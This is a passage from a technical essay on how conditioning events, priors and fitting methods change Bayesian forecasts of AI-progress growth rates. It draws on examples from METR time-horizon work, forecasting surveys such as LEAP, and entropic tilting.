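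The ESS can miss such a failure. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) point out in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* that the formula never gives less than 1, even when the true value is close to zero. The formula also does not depend on the quantity being estimated, so the same weights can be fine for the average of g but useless for the chance that g exceeds 6. Some programs replace the weighted runs with an unweighted sample drawn in proportion to the weights. The ESS is then N, even if the new sample consists of one run copied N times. A simple safeguard is to repeat the whole calculation with fresh draws and compare the answers.

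### Posterior sampling for models with many parameters

For independent parameters, the relative entropies add, so the numbers of draws required for each parameter multiply. Ten parameters, each as well measured as g after one exact observation, would need around 1,400 draws instead of two, and twenty would need around two million.

Hierarchical models easily reach such numbers. In these models, the parameters belong to groups, and the analyst estimates the variation between groups along with the other parameters. For example, each AI company could have its own growth rate, drawn from a normal distribution across companies with mean μ and variance ω². If μ is 3 and ω² is 1, a company that gains 4 doublings in a year has an estimated growth rate of 3.8, as in the toy model. If ω² is 0.25, the estimate is 3.5. The analyst estimates ω² from all the companies' data, so each company's estimate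 depends partly on the other companies. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

The standard way to fit such a model is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which explores the posterior directly:

1. Write down the prior density times the likelihood as a function of all the parameters.
2. Start anywhere, and propose a small random change to the parameters.
3. Accept the change if the function rises. If it falls, accept with a probability equal to the new value divided by the old one, and otherwise stay put.
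4. Repeat thousands of times, discard the early steps, and treat the rest as draws from the posterior.

Only ratios matter in step 3, so the denominator of Bayes' rule, P(X), cancels out. Unlike filtering, the method needs a formula for the likelihood. Successive draws are also correlated, and the ESS formula above doesn't apply to them.

Random changes become inefficient when there are many parameters. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses the slope of the log posterior to propose longer moves that the sampler will still probably accept. In *Sampling the Funnel*, Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida (2026) cite a result that, for independent, identically distributed parameters, going from one parameter to 10,000 shrinks the workable step by a factor of 100 for random moves but only 10 for Hamiltonian ones. In *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Hierarchical Models*, Betancourt and Girolami (2013) found the method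 at least ten times as efficient as two older samplers and wrote that it is often the only practical option for the most complex models.

The typical failure comes from a funnel-shaped posterior. When ω is small, all the companies' growth rates must lie very close to μ, so the posterior narrows to a neck. Steps that suit the wide part are too long for the neck, and the sampler may never enter it. Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida warn that the usual plots can look normal when this happens. The analyst would then conclude that companies differ more than the data imply. A common remedy is to write each growth rate as μ + ω·z and sample z, which has a standard normal prior whatever ω is. This helps when the data for each company are weak, but when the data are strong the funnel reappears in the new coordinates.

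Maximum likelihood is an alternative to posterior sampling for fitting a hierarchical model. Nguyen and Fithian used it to fit a model in which each of METR's 228 tasks has a hidden difficulty that depends on its human time, its family (one of 79), and chance. Maximum likelihood produces one best set of parameters. A conditional forecast averages over all the plausible sets, so it also requires their spread, which posterior sampling gives directly.

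### Imposing another party's forecast

Sometimes the new information is a prediction. For example, a survey might find that experts expect 4 doublings this year, and the analyst might want to know what the model would look like if its forecast matched theirs. West (2020), in *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting*, argues that imposing a number this way is often more a decision problem than an inference problem, because the number did not come from the model's own probabilities.

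The usual technique is minimum-relative-entropy reweighting, also known as entropic tilting. Robertson, Tallman and Whiteman (2002), in *Forecasting Using Relative Entropy*, used it to make a statistical model of the US economy agree with the interest rates implied by futures markets, and the journal version followed in 2005. It works as follows:

1. Simulate the model many times with equal weights.
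2. Write the outside forecast as a condition on an average, such as "the mean gain is 4".
3. Among all the sets of weights that satisfy the condition, find the one with the smallest relative entropy from the original. For a mean, the weights are always proportional to exp(γ·dᵢ), where dᵢ is the gain in run i, and a computer searches for the right γ.
4. Apply the same weights to everything else in the runs, including the parameters.

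In the toy model γ is 0.8, and the expected g rises to 3.8, as it would if the analyst had observed a gain of 4. But the standard deviation of g stays at 1, because a mean forecast shifts the distribution without narrowing it. An observation would reduce the standard deviation to 0.45. If the survey also implies a variance for this year's gain, the analyst can impose that too. A variance of 0.25 reduces the standard deviation of g to 0.6, and a variance of zero makes tilting the same as ordinary conditioning.

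Forecasters more often publish medians. A median of 4 requires half the weight to lie above 4, where the toy model originally puts 19%, so the tilt multiplies the weight of each run above 4 by 2.7 and each run below 4 by 0.61. *A Logic for Default Reasoning About Probabilities* (2013) shows that for conditions like this, tilting is equivalent to Jeffrey's rule, an older method for updating on uncertain evidence. The expected g rises only to 3.50, because the runs below 4 keep their relative weights and still average 2.6 doublings. Adding the experts' quartiles would bring the result closer to what they believe.

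*On Entropic Tilting and Predictive Conditioning* (Tallman and West, 2022) extends the method to bounds. If the experts expect at least 4 doublings, the closest set of weights is the one for exactly 4. Tallman and West also use the ESS to judge how consistent the model is with the condition. A low ESS means the outside forecast conflicts with the model, though it doesn't show which is wrong. Robertson and colleagues found that large distortions only sometimes went with more accurate forecasts.

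The method can also have no solution. With a finite sample, this happens if every simulated gain is below the required mean. It can also happen when tilting the time horizon itself. If the number of doublings is normal, the horizon in hours is log-normal, and its upper tail is so heavy that no exponential tilt can raise its mean. A sample of 1,000 runs will still give an answer, but that answer will depend heavily on the few largest horizons. Tilting the logarithm of the horizon avoids this.

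Conditional forecasts cause a different problem. Suppose the analyst's model gives a 50% chance that AI solves a benchmark by June and, if it does, a 50% chance that it reaches a milestone by December. An expert puts the second probability at 90%. Imposing this by minimum relative entropy lowers the chance of solving the benchmark from 50% to 41%, although the expert expressed no view on that chance. Grove and Halpern (2013), in *Probability Update*, discuss a well-known puzzle of this form and argue for ordinary conditioning instead. In practice, the analyst treats the expert's statement as data and asks how likely the expert would be to make it in each possible world. This takes more work but avoids changing a probability for no reason.

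### Pooling published estimates

Every method so far needs a prior, and analysts often build one from several published estimates of the same parameter:

1. Convert the estimates to the same quantity and unit.
2. Give each one a weight and a spread.
3. Combine them into one distribution, using a rule that fits the reason they disagree.
4. Draw the parameter from that distribution in each run.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combined four estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. In natural-log units per year, they were 1.17 from the prices of open models, 0.99 from language-model training, 0.92 from image recognition, and 0.09 from training improvements that work equally well at any scale. He weighted the first estimate at one half and the others at one sixth each, and used the weighted average, 0.92, as the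 median of a log-normal prior. He set the prior's log standard deviation to 0.40 by averaging the uncertainties of the individual sources.

That spread reflects the uncertainty in each source's estimate, but not how far apart the estimates are. The estimate of 0.09 lies almost six standard deviations below the median, so the prior practically rules out a value that one of its four sources reported. Tadepalli calls his rule a linear pool, but statisticians normally use that name for a mixture, in which one draw in six would come from the distribution around 0.09. The mixture's log standard deviation would be about 1.0. At the other extreme, treating the four estimates as independent measurements of a single number would give 0.43, which isn't close to any of them, with a log standard deviation of only 0.18.

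The choice has little effect on the answer to Tadepalli's main question, whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips and researchers. In his model, this requires efficiency to grow faster than research effort. That happens in 56% of his 200,000 draws, and the mixture would give about 57%. The two figures are close because the low estimate has already pulled down his median. The choice affects the tails more. For example, the chance that efficiency grows less than half as fast as research effort is about 4% with his prior and 19% with the mixture.

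Sustained acceleration in the model also requires capability to grow fast enough, which holds in 85% of draws. Both conditions hold in 49%. Tadepalli draws the six inputs independently because they come from unrelated data sources, but unrelated sources can describe related quantities. For example, his figure for software's share of horizon growth comes from a study that calculates it from the rate of algorithmic progress, so faster algorithmic progress would probably mean both a higher share and faster efficiency growth. If the two conditions hold in 56% and 85% of draws, the joint figure must lie between 41% and 56% however they are related, which limits the error from assuming independence here.

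Drawing two inputs independently can be much worse when people have already measured their product. For example, the horizon trend of 3.3 doublings a year is the product of the exponent b and the yearly doublings of effective compute. An analyst who independently draws b between 0.68 and 1 and yearly growth in effective compute between tenfold and thirtyfold will simulate trends from 2.3 to 4.9 doublings a year, most of which contradict the measured trend. The analyst can instead draw the trend and one factor and calculate the other, or draw both factors independently and discard the runs that miss the trend.

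### Choosing a method

The table gives the toy model's answer for five things that a figure of 4 could mean.

| What the 4 is | Method | Expected g | Standard deviation of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact measurement | Weighting | 3.80 | 0.45 |
| A measurement rounded to the nearest half | Filtering | 3.79 | 0.46 |
| A report with an error of 1 | Weighting | 3.44 | 0.75 |
| Someone's mean forecast, adopted | Tilting | 3.80 | 1.00 |
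| Someone's median forecast, adopted | Tilting | 3.50 | 1.07 |

Filtering suits yes-or-no events in models that can only be simulated, as long as the event isn't too rare. Weighting uses the same runs more efficiently when the evidence is a measurement with a stated error. Posterior sampling is worth the effort when there are many related parameters and the likelihood has a formula, as with benchmark results for dozens of models. Pooling comes before all three because it supplies the prior.

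Forecasts by other people require the most judgement. Tilting is appropriate for working out what the model would look like if the forecast were right. An analyst who wants to learn from the forecast should instead treat it as a noisy report, with an error based on the forecaster's record. The error should be larger if the forecaster drew on the same METR chart that the analyst used to set the prior, because the analyst has already counted part of the evidence behind the forecast.

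## How the choice of conditioning event changes the update

In the toy model, conditioning on a gain of exactly 4 doublings raises the forecaster's expected growth rate from 3 to 3.8. Real forecasts usually condition on a score passing some level or on progress counting as "rapid", and rarely on an exact number. The wording of the event can change the update as much as the forecaster's beliefs do.

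### Exact values and thresholds

The forecaster initially gives this year's gain an 18.6% chance of being at least 4. If she learns only that the gain was at least 4, she expects g to be 4.29. Gains of 5 or 6 doublings also meet that condition, so the average qualifying gain is 4.61, and 3 + 0.8·(4.61 − 3) = 4.29. The standard deviation of g falls from 1 to 0.61, compared with 0.45 after an exact observation, because she doesn't know which qualifying gain occurred.

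Someone who hears "4.29 after a year with 4" and takes the 4 to mean exactly 4 rather than at least 4 will calculate a slope of 1.29 and, since it is above 1, wrongly conclude that she expects growth to accelerate. The choice of event can also reverse the direction of the update. Learning that the gain was exactly 2 lowers her expected g to 2.2, but learning that it was at least 2 raises it to 3.29, because that rules out only the worst years.

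Exact events also have probability zero, so an analyst has to condition on ever narrower bands around them, like those used in filtering. The result can depend on how the band's width varies.

Suppose the event is that this year's gain exactly equaled the underlying rate g, with no contribution from luck. One analyst keeps the simulated years in which the gain and g differ by less than 0.01 doublings, and gets an expected g of 3, because luck is unrelated to g. Another keeps the years in which the gain is within 1% of g, and gets 3.33. A 1% tolerance is twice as wide at 4 doublings as at 2, so the second analyst keeps a larger share of the years with fast rates, however small the tolerance. Mathematicians call this dependence on the type of tolerance the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox.

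Neither analyst has made a mistake, because "exactly on trend" is incomplete until someone specifies how they would measure it. Conditioning on an observed gain of exactly 4 is unambiguous as long as the width of the tolerance band depends only on the observed gain. Conditioning on a measured speed-up is more likely to be ambiguous, because a speed-up is a ratio of two uncertain rates. An analyst who filters simulations for progress at twice the historical rate should therefore base the tolerance on the error of the actual measurement.

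### How much an event is worth

The choice of threshold also affects how much there is to learn. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, measure this by the value of information, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about a target question from learning whether an event happened. For a yes-or-no target, the formula is

VOI = H(p) − q·H(p₁) − (1 − q)·H(p₀)

Here p is the current probability of the target, q is the probability of the event, and p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of the target if the event does or does not happen. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

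H(x) = −x·log2(x) − (1 − x)·log2(1 − x)

It equals 1 for an even chance and 0 for a certainty.

Consider again the forecaster who was torn between doubling times of four and eight months. She gave the year-end milestone a 45% chance, or 62.5% after a strong benchmark result. The result itself has a 40% chance, and without it the milestone's probability falls to 33.3%, so

VOI = 0.993 − 0.4·0.954 − 0.6·0.918 ≈ 0.06 bits

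The same result provides about 0.12 bits of information about the doubling time. It is relevant to the milestone only through the doubling time, so it can't provide more information about the milestone than that.

The value of information is the same thing as mutual information, which also works for continuous quantities. In the toy model, observing this year's exact gain provides

½·log2(1 + τ²/σ²) = ½·log2(5) = 1.16 bits

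about g. With normal distributions, one bit corresponds to halving the standard deviation, and the observation does slightly better than that. Learning only whether the gain reached a threshold is worth much less.

| Threshold (doublings) | Chance of reaching it | Expected g if reached | Expected g if missed | Value for g (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.4% | 3.29 | 1.71 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 50% | 3.71 | 2.29 | 0.54 |
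| 4 | 18.6% | 4.29 | 2.71 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 3.7% | 4.96 | 2.93 | 0.13 |

Of the four events, a gain of at least 5 is the least useful to ask about. It would change her expectations the most if it happened, but she will almost certainly learn that it did not, which would change them little.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find valuable questions by interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that had at least a 10% chance and would change that probability substantially. The researchers wrote 75 questions from the answers and collected conditional forecasts from eight superforecasters.

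Among questions that resolve by 2030, the ones from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The best interview question, about AI causing large-scale deaths with an ineffectual response, was worth 6.3% of the maximum possible value, compared with 0.3% for the best platform question. Eight people making quick judgements about small probabilities can't rank questions precisely, but a ninefold difference is large.

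These values apply only to that target. A question about AI reaching parity with human intelligence had 0.14% of the maximum value, but it would presumably be far more valuable for estimating a growth rate. The value also depends on the forecaster. Superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harms, while the experts also valued questions about whether developers had aligned AI with human intentions.

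Dai and colleagues tested whether language models can find informative events, using market prices in place of interviews. They took 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and gave each of eight models up to ten news articles per question. For each question, each model had to propose one event that would resolve within a 30-day window and change people's beliefs about the market question. Another model determined when the event resolved, and the researchers compared the average price in the 24 hours before and after. They scored each change by its relative entropy, which on average equals the value of information if prices behave like coherent probabilities.

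Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for moments chosen at random. Only three of the eight models beat random timing by a statistically significant margin. Scores rose with general capability (a correlation of 0.90 with the Epoch Capabilities Index), so newer models would probably do better. The method can rate a model but not a single event, because only one of an event's two outcomes occurs and prices move for unrelated reasons.

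Two models' proposals for one market show how much the threshold for a conditioning event can affect the update. The market question was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. One proposed condition was that French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and the other was that they would arrest and charge one. The arrests moved the market by 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when traders had already taken most of the news into account, and moved it by 0.002 bits. A forecast conditional on an independent evaluator confirming a benchmark score could also change little if the developer had announced the score weeks earlier.

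### A survey about faster AI research

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the conditional trees study, published a pilot survey on whether automated research would speed up AI progress. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029.

The definition uses effective compute, and compares two models by assuming a team has about three months to adapt the older one's algorithms to more compute. A threefold acceleration means that effective compute grows at least as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, so its average doubling time is at most a third of what it was in those six years. Because no benchmark covers such different models, a hypothetical panel of experts judges their relative economic value.

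The experts' median probability was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. When participants then supposed that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median rose to 20.5% and the superforecasters' rose to 18%.

METR concludes that observing whether AI becomes competitive on such projects would resolve most of the two groups' disagreement about acceleration. The medians do come much closer if it happens, but they should move apart if it doesn't. Suppose each pair of medians belonged to one person who gave the event a 20% chance. Without the event, the superforecaster's probability would have to fall to 5.5%, while the expert's would stay at about 19.9%, so the gap would grow from 12 points to more than 14. This is only a rough guide, because group medians don't have to average out as one person's probabilities do. But a conditional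 forecast for one outcome doesn't by itself show how the other outcome would change the forecasts.

The same two imaginary people would also have very different likelihood ratios. Going from 8% to 18% multiplies the odds by 2.5, so the superforecaster must think success on month-long projects is 2.5 times as probable with a threefold acceleration as without one. For the expert, the ratio is 1.03. An expert could get that ratio by expecting success either way, or by thinking that other obstacles would limit acceleration.

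Supposing high scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine learning problems, changed both groups' forecasts very little. METR explains that many participants already expected AI to exceed human performance on it by 2027. An expected event can't move a forecast far, because

P(Y|X) ≤ P(Y)/P(X)

If X has a 90% chance, for example, it can raise a 20% forecast to at most 22.2%.

The expectation was reasonable, since AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) reported in May that OpenAI's o4-mini had already passed the median human expert when given 32 hours. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the top score at the end of 2024 was 0.61, on a scale where 1 is a strong human baseline. The median forecast for the end of 2025 among the 421 people in AI Digest's survey was 1.1, and the result was 1.13. Some respondents had seen OpenAI's announcement of its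 o3 model before answering, and AI Digest notes that these respondents were generally more bullish, so even this unconditional median partly reflects that news.

A measurement that matches expectations can still be informative. If the toy forecaster observes a gain of exactly 3, her expected g stays at 3, but the standard deviation of g falls from 1 to 0.45. Similarly, learning that a score was 1.13 is more useful than learning only that it exceeded the human level. The size of the update also depends on how relevant the benchmark is to the forecast. One participant in METR's survey pointed out that RE-Bench doesn't seem to test novelty or open-ended planning, so even a surprising score might have changed that person's forecast only slightly.

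A third supposition, that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, had a larger effect. Under that supposition, the experts considered a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more skeptical. This event is close to the outcome, so it is informative but less useful as an early sign.

With only eight participants, the medians are very uncertain. If the experts were a random sample, the range from the second-lowest to the second-highest answer would contain the wider population's median 93% of the time. METR reports that participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on several questions, so that range can be very wide. The experts also weren't a random sample. METR invited people who had done AI research or had experience forecasting AI, and warns that they don't represent the field.

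A small survey can show the direction of an update because each person answers with and without the condition. If the condition made no difference and each person's answer were equally likely to rise or fall, the chance that at least nine of ten would rise would be about 1%. The size of the update, which a growth parameter depends on, is much harder to establish.

### Events that people read differently

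Conditional forecasts are comparable only if forecasters interpret the condition the same way. METR's participants also estimated the chance of extreme events in society, such as energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median was above 18% for each event and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%, and the gap remained when they assumed a threefold acceleration. METR found from the written explanations that experts generally took such an acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence, while superforecasters were split on whether it did. Some of the disagreement may therefore have come from different interpretations of the condition.

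"Month-long projects" is also ambiguous because AI's time horizon depends on the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that the 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks than on METR's tasks. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, so with a doubling time of 3.6 months and a constant gap, AI would reach a one-month horizon on the easily checked tasks almost 16 months earlier than on METR's. The growth rate implied by a forecast therefore depends heavily on which tasks the forecaster had in mind.

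The best-documented dispute of this kind concerns the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of experts. In 2025 the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms every freelance software engineer and shortens years of research to months or less. The institute first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

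*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) objected that even the slow scenario required a great deal of progress, which might lead people to treat it as a minimum. A co-author of the institute's report replied that the question was about the best match, so anything slower than the slow scenario would also count as slow. Some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. In February 2026, METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which is comparable to the scenario's level for software, though METR's tasks are not freelance jobs. The scenario also includes household robots that can load a dishwasher, so one part can come true long before another.

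A best match is a threshold event with an unstated threshold. Suppose the three scenarios described 2, 3 and 4 doublings a year. "Rapid" would then be the best match for any rate above 3.5. The toy forecaster would give that a 31% chance and expect g to be 4.14 if it happened. If the institute had kept the same labels but made every scenario one doubling a year faster, "rapid" would mean a rate above 4.5, with a 7% chance and an expected g of 4.94.

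In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal analyzes in detail another problem that the wording caused. The institute asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best match in 2030, not how probable rapid progress was. The two numbers differ if panelists can be wrong or disagree. In titotal's example, someone who puts rapid progress at 23% but thinks the panel is slightly biased towards choosing it should answer about 35% under squared error, which the institute uses for scoring. Under absolute error, the best answer would be 20%.

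The error is even larger in the opposite direction. Suppose a respondent expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% otherwise. An answer of 23% then implies a probability of rapid progress of only (0.23 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or about 4%. Many respondents probably gave their own probability instead, and at least one superforecaster said so publicly, but nobody can now tell which question each person answered.

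The institute corrected its wording but defended the design. It argued that it can score predictions about a future panel, whereas people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, and that a panel's judgement is more reliable than an individual's. These are good reasons to ask about the panel, but they don't make the answer a probability of rapid progress. titotal recommends also asking for the respondent's own probability, which would let a reader separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the panel.

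*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used similar scenarios as conditions for economic forecasts. The researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 14%. Their median forecast for annual US growth in 2045–2049 was 2.5% unconditionally and 3.5% given rapid progress.

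The economists' combined 80% range for growth in 2025–2029 was wider when they assumed rapid AI progress (1.2% to 6.4%) than without that condition (0.7% to 4.6%). The value of information can't be negative on average across outcomes, but a particular outcome can leave people less certain than before. Karger and colleagues also found that most disagreement about long-run economic outcomes came from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different views of how fast AI would progress. A conditional growth forecast of this kind therefore contains little information about capability parameters.

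Depending on the question and date, between 11% and 21% of the economists' forecasts were incoherent, meaning that their answers could not all be true together, even though the researchers had checked for inconsistencies and invited people to revise their answers. For example, suppose an economist's unconditional growth forecast is 2.5%, with a standard deviation of 1 point and therefore a variance of 1. She gives the rapid scenario a 20% chance and expects growth of 5% in it, with a standard deviation of 2 points. That scenario alone contributes 0.2·(2² + 2.5²), or 2.05, to the unconditional variance. The other scenarios can only add to this, so the total cannot be 1.

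### Events that bring other information with them

A well-defined event can still be evidence about several things at once. The economists' median forecast for growth in 2025–2029 rose from 2.5% to 3.3% when they assumed the rapid-progress scenario. That scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, which can't have caused the earlier growth. The economists must have inferred that a world with such AI in 2030 would already have been growing faster.

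The same issue affects the study's estimate of job losses. The economists expected the share of US adults in the labor force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and to 59.2% if it is slow. Karger and colleagues attribute the 4.2-point difference, roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. They caution that worlds with rapid AI progress probably differ in other ways from worlds with slow progress, so the difference is not a clean causal effect. For example, a war or recession that slowed AI would also affect employment.

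Capability forecasts are often conditional on compute spending, which can itself be evidence about the scaling exponent. Suppose the exponent that relates the time horizon to effective compute is equally likely to be 1 or 0.5. Companies have seen how much their models improve with more compute, so they sharply increase spending with probability 0.6 if the exponent is 1 and 0.3 if it is 0.5. Learning of the increase raises the probability of the higher exponent to two thirds and the expected exponent from 0.75 to 0.83. If effective compute then doubles four times, the forecaster should expect 3.3 doublings of the horizon. If a government had ordered the same spending for unrelated reasons, the expected exponent would stay at 0.75 and the forecaster should expect 3 doublings.

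Conditioning on a policy clause can lower the expected growth rate. Many forecasters add "provided nobody deliberately slows development". In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland and colleagues attached such a clause to their November 2026 forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Suppose growth is equally likely to be 2 or 4 doublings a year, and the chance that governments or companies intervene is 10% in the slow case and 40% in the fast one. Learning that nobody intervened lowers the expected rate from 3 to 2.8, because faster growth is more likely to provoke intervention. Most forecasters who use the clause probably mean only that they are leaving intervention out of the calculation, in which case their expected rate stays at 3. A reader needs to know which meaning was intended before inferring a growth rate from the forecast.

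AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates when later milestones would follow if a superhuman coder, an AI that can do the work of the best human programmers in AI research, arrived in March 2027 and training compute did not increase. The compute assumption makes sense only in this second way, as part of a calculation that holds compute fixed. A company with such an AI would have every reason to buy more compute, so most worlds that met both conditions would be unusual, perhaps because of a chip shortage. Read as a fixed-compute calculation, the forecast estimates the effect of automated research alone. Predicting when the milestones would actually arrive requires adding the growth in compute back in.

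*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, a 2025 research note, models the horizon as a function of compute and algorithms. It finds that slower compute growth could delay a one-month horizon at 80% success by seven years relative to the trend. The forecast is conditional on no software-only singularity, meaning no runaway acceleration in which AI improves its own software without extra hardware. This condition excludes a scenario that could change the expected delay. Someone who gave such a singularity a 30% chance, and thought it would eliminate the delay, would expect a delay of 4.9 years. The note also started from a doubling time of seven months, about twice the recent figure, so the seven years would need recalculating today.

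### Results that people publish because they are striking

Forecasters often condition on a result because it made the news. Whether they need to correct for this depends on what they would have seen otherwise.

Suppose a lab measures one gain each year, publishes it only if it is at least 4, and this year publishes 4.5. The forecaster should raise her expected g to 4.2, just as she would if the lab published everything. For each value of g, the probability of seeing a published 4.5 is the same as the probability of a gain of 4.5, so the publication rule doesn't change the likelihood. The rule does matter if the lab publishes nothing, because the gain must then have been below 4, and her expected g falls to 2.71.

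A correction is necessary if she sees only the best of several results. Suppose the lab runs ten benchmarks, each of which measures g with an independent error of 0.5, and announces only the largest gain, which is 4. The likelihood is then the probability density for one benchmark showing 4 while the other nine show less:

P(largest is 4 | g) = 10·f(4|g)·F(4|g)⁹

Here f is the density of a single result at 4, and F is the probability that a single result falls below 4. If g were 3.8, the other nine results would be very unlikely to all stay below 4. The expected g with ten benchmarks is therefore 3.22, compared with 3.51 for three benchmarks and 3.80 for one. An analyst who doesn't know how many benchmarks the lab tried can put a prior on the number and average over it.

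For each question in their market data, Dai and colleagues also identified, in hindsight, the moment in the 30-day window with the largest price change around it. These changes averaged 0.129 bits, about 18 times the figure for random moments, and the researchers warn that the largest moves may reflect noise. Someone who used these moments to estimate the usual effect of news would greatly overestimate it.

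Selection can also make progress look slower. A record is the best result among the models tested, so testing fewer models produces lower records at the same underlying growth rate. For example, the RE-Bench score of 1.13 came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI notes that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if evaluated.

Forecasters can also overcorrect for underreporting. In AI Digest's survey, many of those who explained their forecasts for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, expected labs to avoid reporting high scores because these would attract scrutiny. The median forecast was 62%, but the result was 82%. Epoch AI considers the exaggerated fear of underreporting one of the two main reasons for the miss. Forecasters who choose the benchmark, models and date before any results appear have much less need to guess what labs will publish.

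## How priors and the assumed growth curve change the update

Two forecasters can condition on the same event, worded the same way, and still infer different growth rates if they start from different priors or assume different growth curves. When data are scarce, either choice can affect the inferred rate more than the event does.

### No prior is neutral

Suppose an analyst knows only that the time horizon's doubling time is between 2 and 12 months. If she treats every value in that range as equally likely, the chance that it is below 4 months is 2/10, or 20%.

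Her colleague thinks in doublings per year, so the same range runs from 1 to 6, and a doubling time below 4 months means more than 3. If he treats every growth rate in that range as equally likely, the chance of that is (6 − 3)/(6 − 1), or 60%.

Both of them claim to know nothing beyond the range. They disagree because the growth rate g is 12/T, where T is the doubling time in months, so equal steps in one are unequal steps in the other. A uniform density of 1/10 per month for T becomes

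p(g) = (1/10)·(12/g²)

which is 36 times as high at 1 doubling a year as at 6. A uniform prior on T is therefore a strong bet on slow growth.

A uniform prior on the logarithm gives 39% whether the analyst starts from T or from g. But this figure depends heavily on the prior's limits. If the longest doubling time is 24 months instead of 12, it falls to 28%.

In 1946 Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that derives the prior from the measurement. The rule gives a uniform prior on the growth rate if the analyst counts doublings per year with a constant error, and a uniform prior on the doubling time if she times each doubling with a constant error in months. She no longer has to choose the unit in which the prior is uniform, but her prior depends on what she plans to measure, which is hard to defend as a description of ignorance.

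Enough data would make the choice of prior unimportant. Suppose one reading of growth is 3 doublings a year, with a standard error of 1. Sixteen independent readings that average 3 would reduce the standard error to 0.25. The table shows the probability of a doubling time below 4 months at each stage.

| Uniform prior on | Before any data | After one reading | After sixteen readings |
|---|---|---|---|
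| Doubling time | 20% | 25% | 43% |
| Logarithm of doubling time | 39% | 38% | 47% |
| Growth rate | 60% | 51% | 50% |

The choice of prior still changes the result by 26 percentage points after one reading, and by 7 after sixteen. Forecasts of AI progress are usually closer to the one-reading case. Sixteen models tested on the same METR tasks aren't sixteen independent readings, because an error in one task's estimated length affects them all.

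### Improbable events and the tails

The update depends on the middle of the prior when a result is ordinary and on the tails when it is surprising. The table compares the toy model with two variants. One replaces the normal prior and the other replaces the normal noise, in each case with a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has the same quartiles as the normal but much heavier tails.

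| Assumption | Expected g after a gain of 4 | Expected g after a gain of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal prior, normal noise | 3.80 | 6.2 |
| Heavy-tailed prior, normal noise | 3.77 | 6.8 |
| Normal prior, heavy-tailed noise | 3.76 | 4.5 |

After a gain of 4, these forecasters' updates look the same. After a gain of 7, the forecaster with a heavy-tailed prior attributes almost all of the result to fast underlying growth, because she always thought such growth was possible. The one with heavy-tailed noise attributes it mostly to an unusual year. Ordinary years can't show who is right, so an analyst who wants to know how heavy a forecaster's tails are has to ask about an extreme result.

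The speed-up that METR reported at Anthropic in November 2026 was a surprise of this kind for the AI Futures Model.

### Priors hidden in the fitting method

Analysts can also impose a prior without meaning to. Until March 2026, METR's program for estimating horizons included a penalty proportional to the square of each AI's slope, which measures how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. This is equivalent to a normal prior on the slope centered on zero, which amounts to assuming that task length hardly affects success. Alexander Barry explains in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that the penalty tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. That made growth look faster than it was. Removing the penalty cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%.

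Barry also tried pulling the slopes towards their average instead of zero. Predictions for task families left out of the fit kept improving as he pulled harder, and the best version gave every AI the same slope. Testing predictions on left-out data is a good way to choose between priors, as long as those data resemble what the analyst wants to predict.

The shape of the success curve is another hidden assumption. Claude Opus 4.6 failed a few very short tasks, and a logistic curve can fit these failures only by becoming shallower, which raises the 50% horizon. When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its performance had improved. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the horizon to about 7 hours. Correcting for noise in the task lengths reduced the 12-hour figure by 36%, though Barry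 is very unsure of that correction. Other corrections raise horizons. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts increases them by 28–47%.

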